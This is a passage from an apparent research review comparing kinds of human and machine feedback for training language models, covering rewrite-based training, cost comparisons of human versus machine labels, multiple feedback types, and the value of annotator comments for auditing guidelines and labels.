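CH-Wang and colleagues came closest to an equal-time test. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the passages an annotator disliked, one at a time, and paired each new version with the one before it, treating the newer as better. They then trained one copy of the model on the resulting 1,303 pairs and another on 277 ordinary comparisons. Four people judged answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings. The model trained on rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on comparisons scored 1465. The gap implies that the model trained on rewrites would win about 73% of direct matchups, but the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 81%.

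That is a promising result for 9% more annotator time. But CH-Wang and colleagues did not train a version on rewrites made without the annotators' feedback, or with feedback written by a language model, so some of the gain may have come from the rewriting itself.

No 2026 study appears to both give commented and bare comparisons equal budgets and test machine-written comments. The nearest, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), compared people's choices with a language model's. The researchers estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while generating and labelling a pair by machine costs 1 to 2 cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or tens of thousands of machine-labelled ones.

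On general helpfulness, machine-labelled pairs did at least as well as human-labelled ones at every budget from $100 to $1,000, but at $13,000 human labels overtook the best machine-labelled result for two of three models. On summaries, human labels never overtook the best machine-labelled result. A language model judged the trained models' answers, and this may have biased the results toward training data labelled by another language model. Still, because of the price difference, a test of human comments should include machine-written ones.

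Small trials can also be misleading. On summaries, one model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. A pilot with 200 commented pairs could therefore fail because it is small, even if the comments are good. The team should train on several fractions of each group's data to see how the results change with the amount. It should also test the mixed plan rather than assume it combines the strengths of both. When Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and machine labels, the result was usually worse than using the better source alone.

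Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared a wider range of feedback in ten simulated tasks, such as running, driving and moving an object with a robot arm. They used six types:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two short stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a stretch of behaviour with a better one
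- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- preferences between two such groups

Software produced all of this feedback from each task's true reward and from programs that had already learned the task. Descriptions and preferences between groups generally produced the best programs, although demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. Descriptions also still worked well when the researchers added errors, but comparisons worked better when there was little feedback.

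Averaging the reward models for all six types matched the best single type on one running task, but did no better than the average single type on a walking task. In a preliminary experiment, combinations of two or three types often beat each of those types alone, as long as they left out corrections, the weakest type in that experiment.

The study supports collecting more than one kind of feedback, but provides little evidence about free-form comments. Its "descriptions" were sets of numbers with exact scores attached, so they couldn't be vague or misread. It also used about 10,000 examples of each type of feedback, whereas a person could make many comparisons in the time it takes to write one careful description. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's closeness to the true reward poorly predicted how well a policy trained on it would perform. This is another reason to compare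 the policies' answers as well as the reward models' accuracy.

### Comments that pay without better training

Comments can be worth collecting even if training on them doesn't produce a better policy. For example, they can reveal faulty instructions. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prefer the more complete summary, and several mark a summary down because it "leaves out the greeting". The developer can then explain that greetings do not count. Without the comments, annotators might have made all 6,000 comparisons with the same misunderstanding.

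Comments also help with auditing labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used set of human preferences were much worse than models trained on another, even after standard cleaning. Comments explaining a few hundred of those choices might have shown what the annotators were judging. Such comments are practical to analyse. In *Activating the Annotator*, two people sorted 240 written reasons by whether each drew on the annotator's own situation, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84).

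Comments can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to include on a form. CH-Wang and colleagues began with a pilot in which three annotators marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The team sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and later annotators used these reasons as a checklist.

Finding faults this way may take far fewer comments than training does. If 1% of answers have a particular fault and annotators always mention it, 300 comments give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they mention it only half the time, the team needs about 600. At three minutes each, 300 comparisons with comments take 15 of the 100 hours, which leaves time for 5,100 comparisons without comments.
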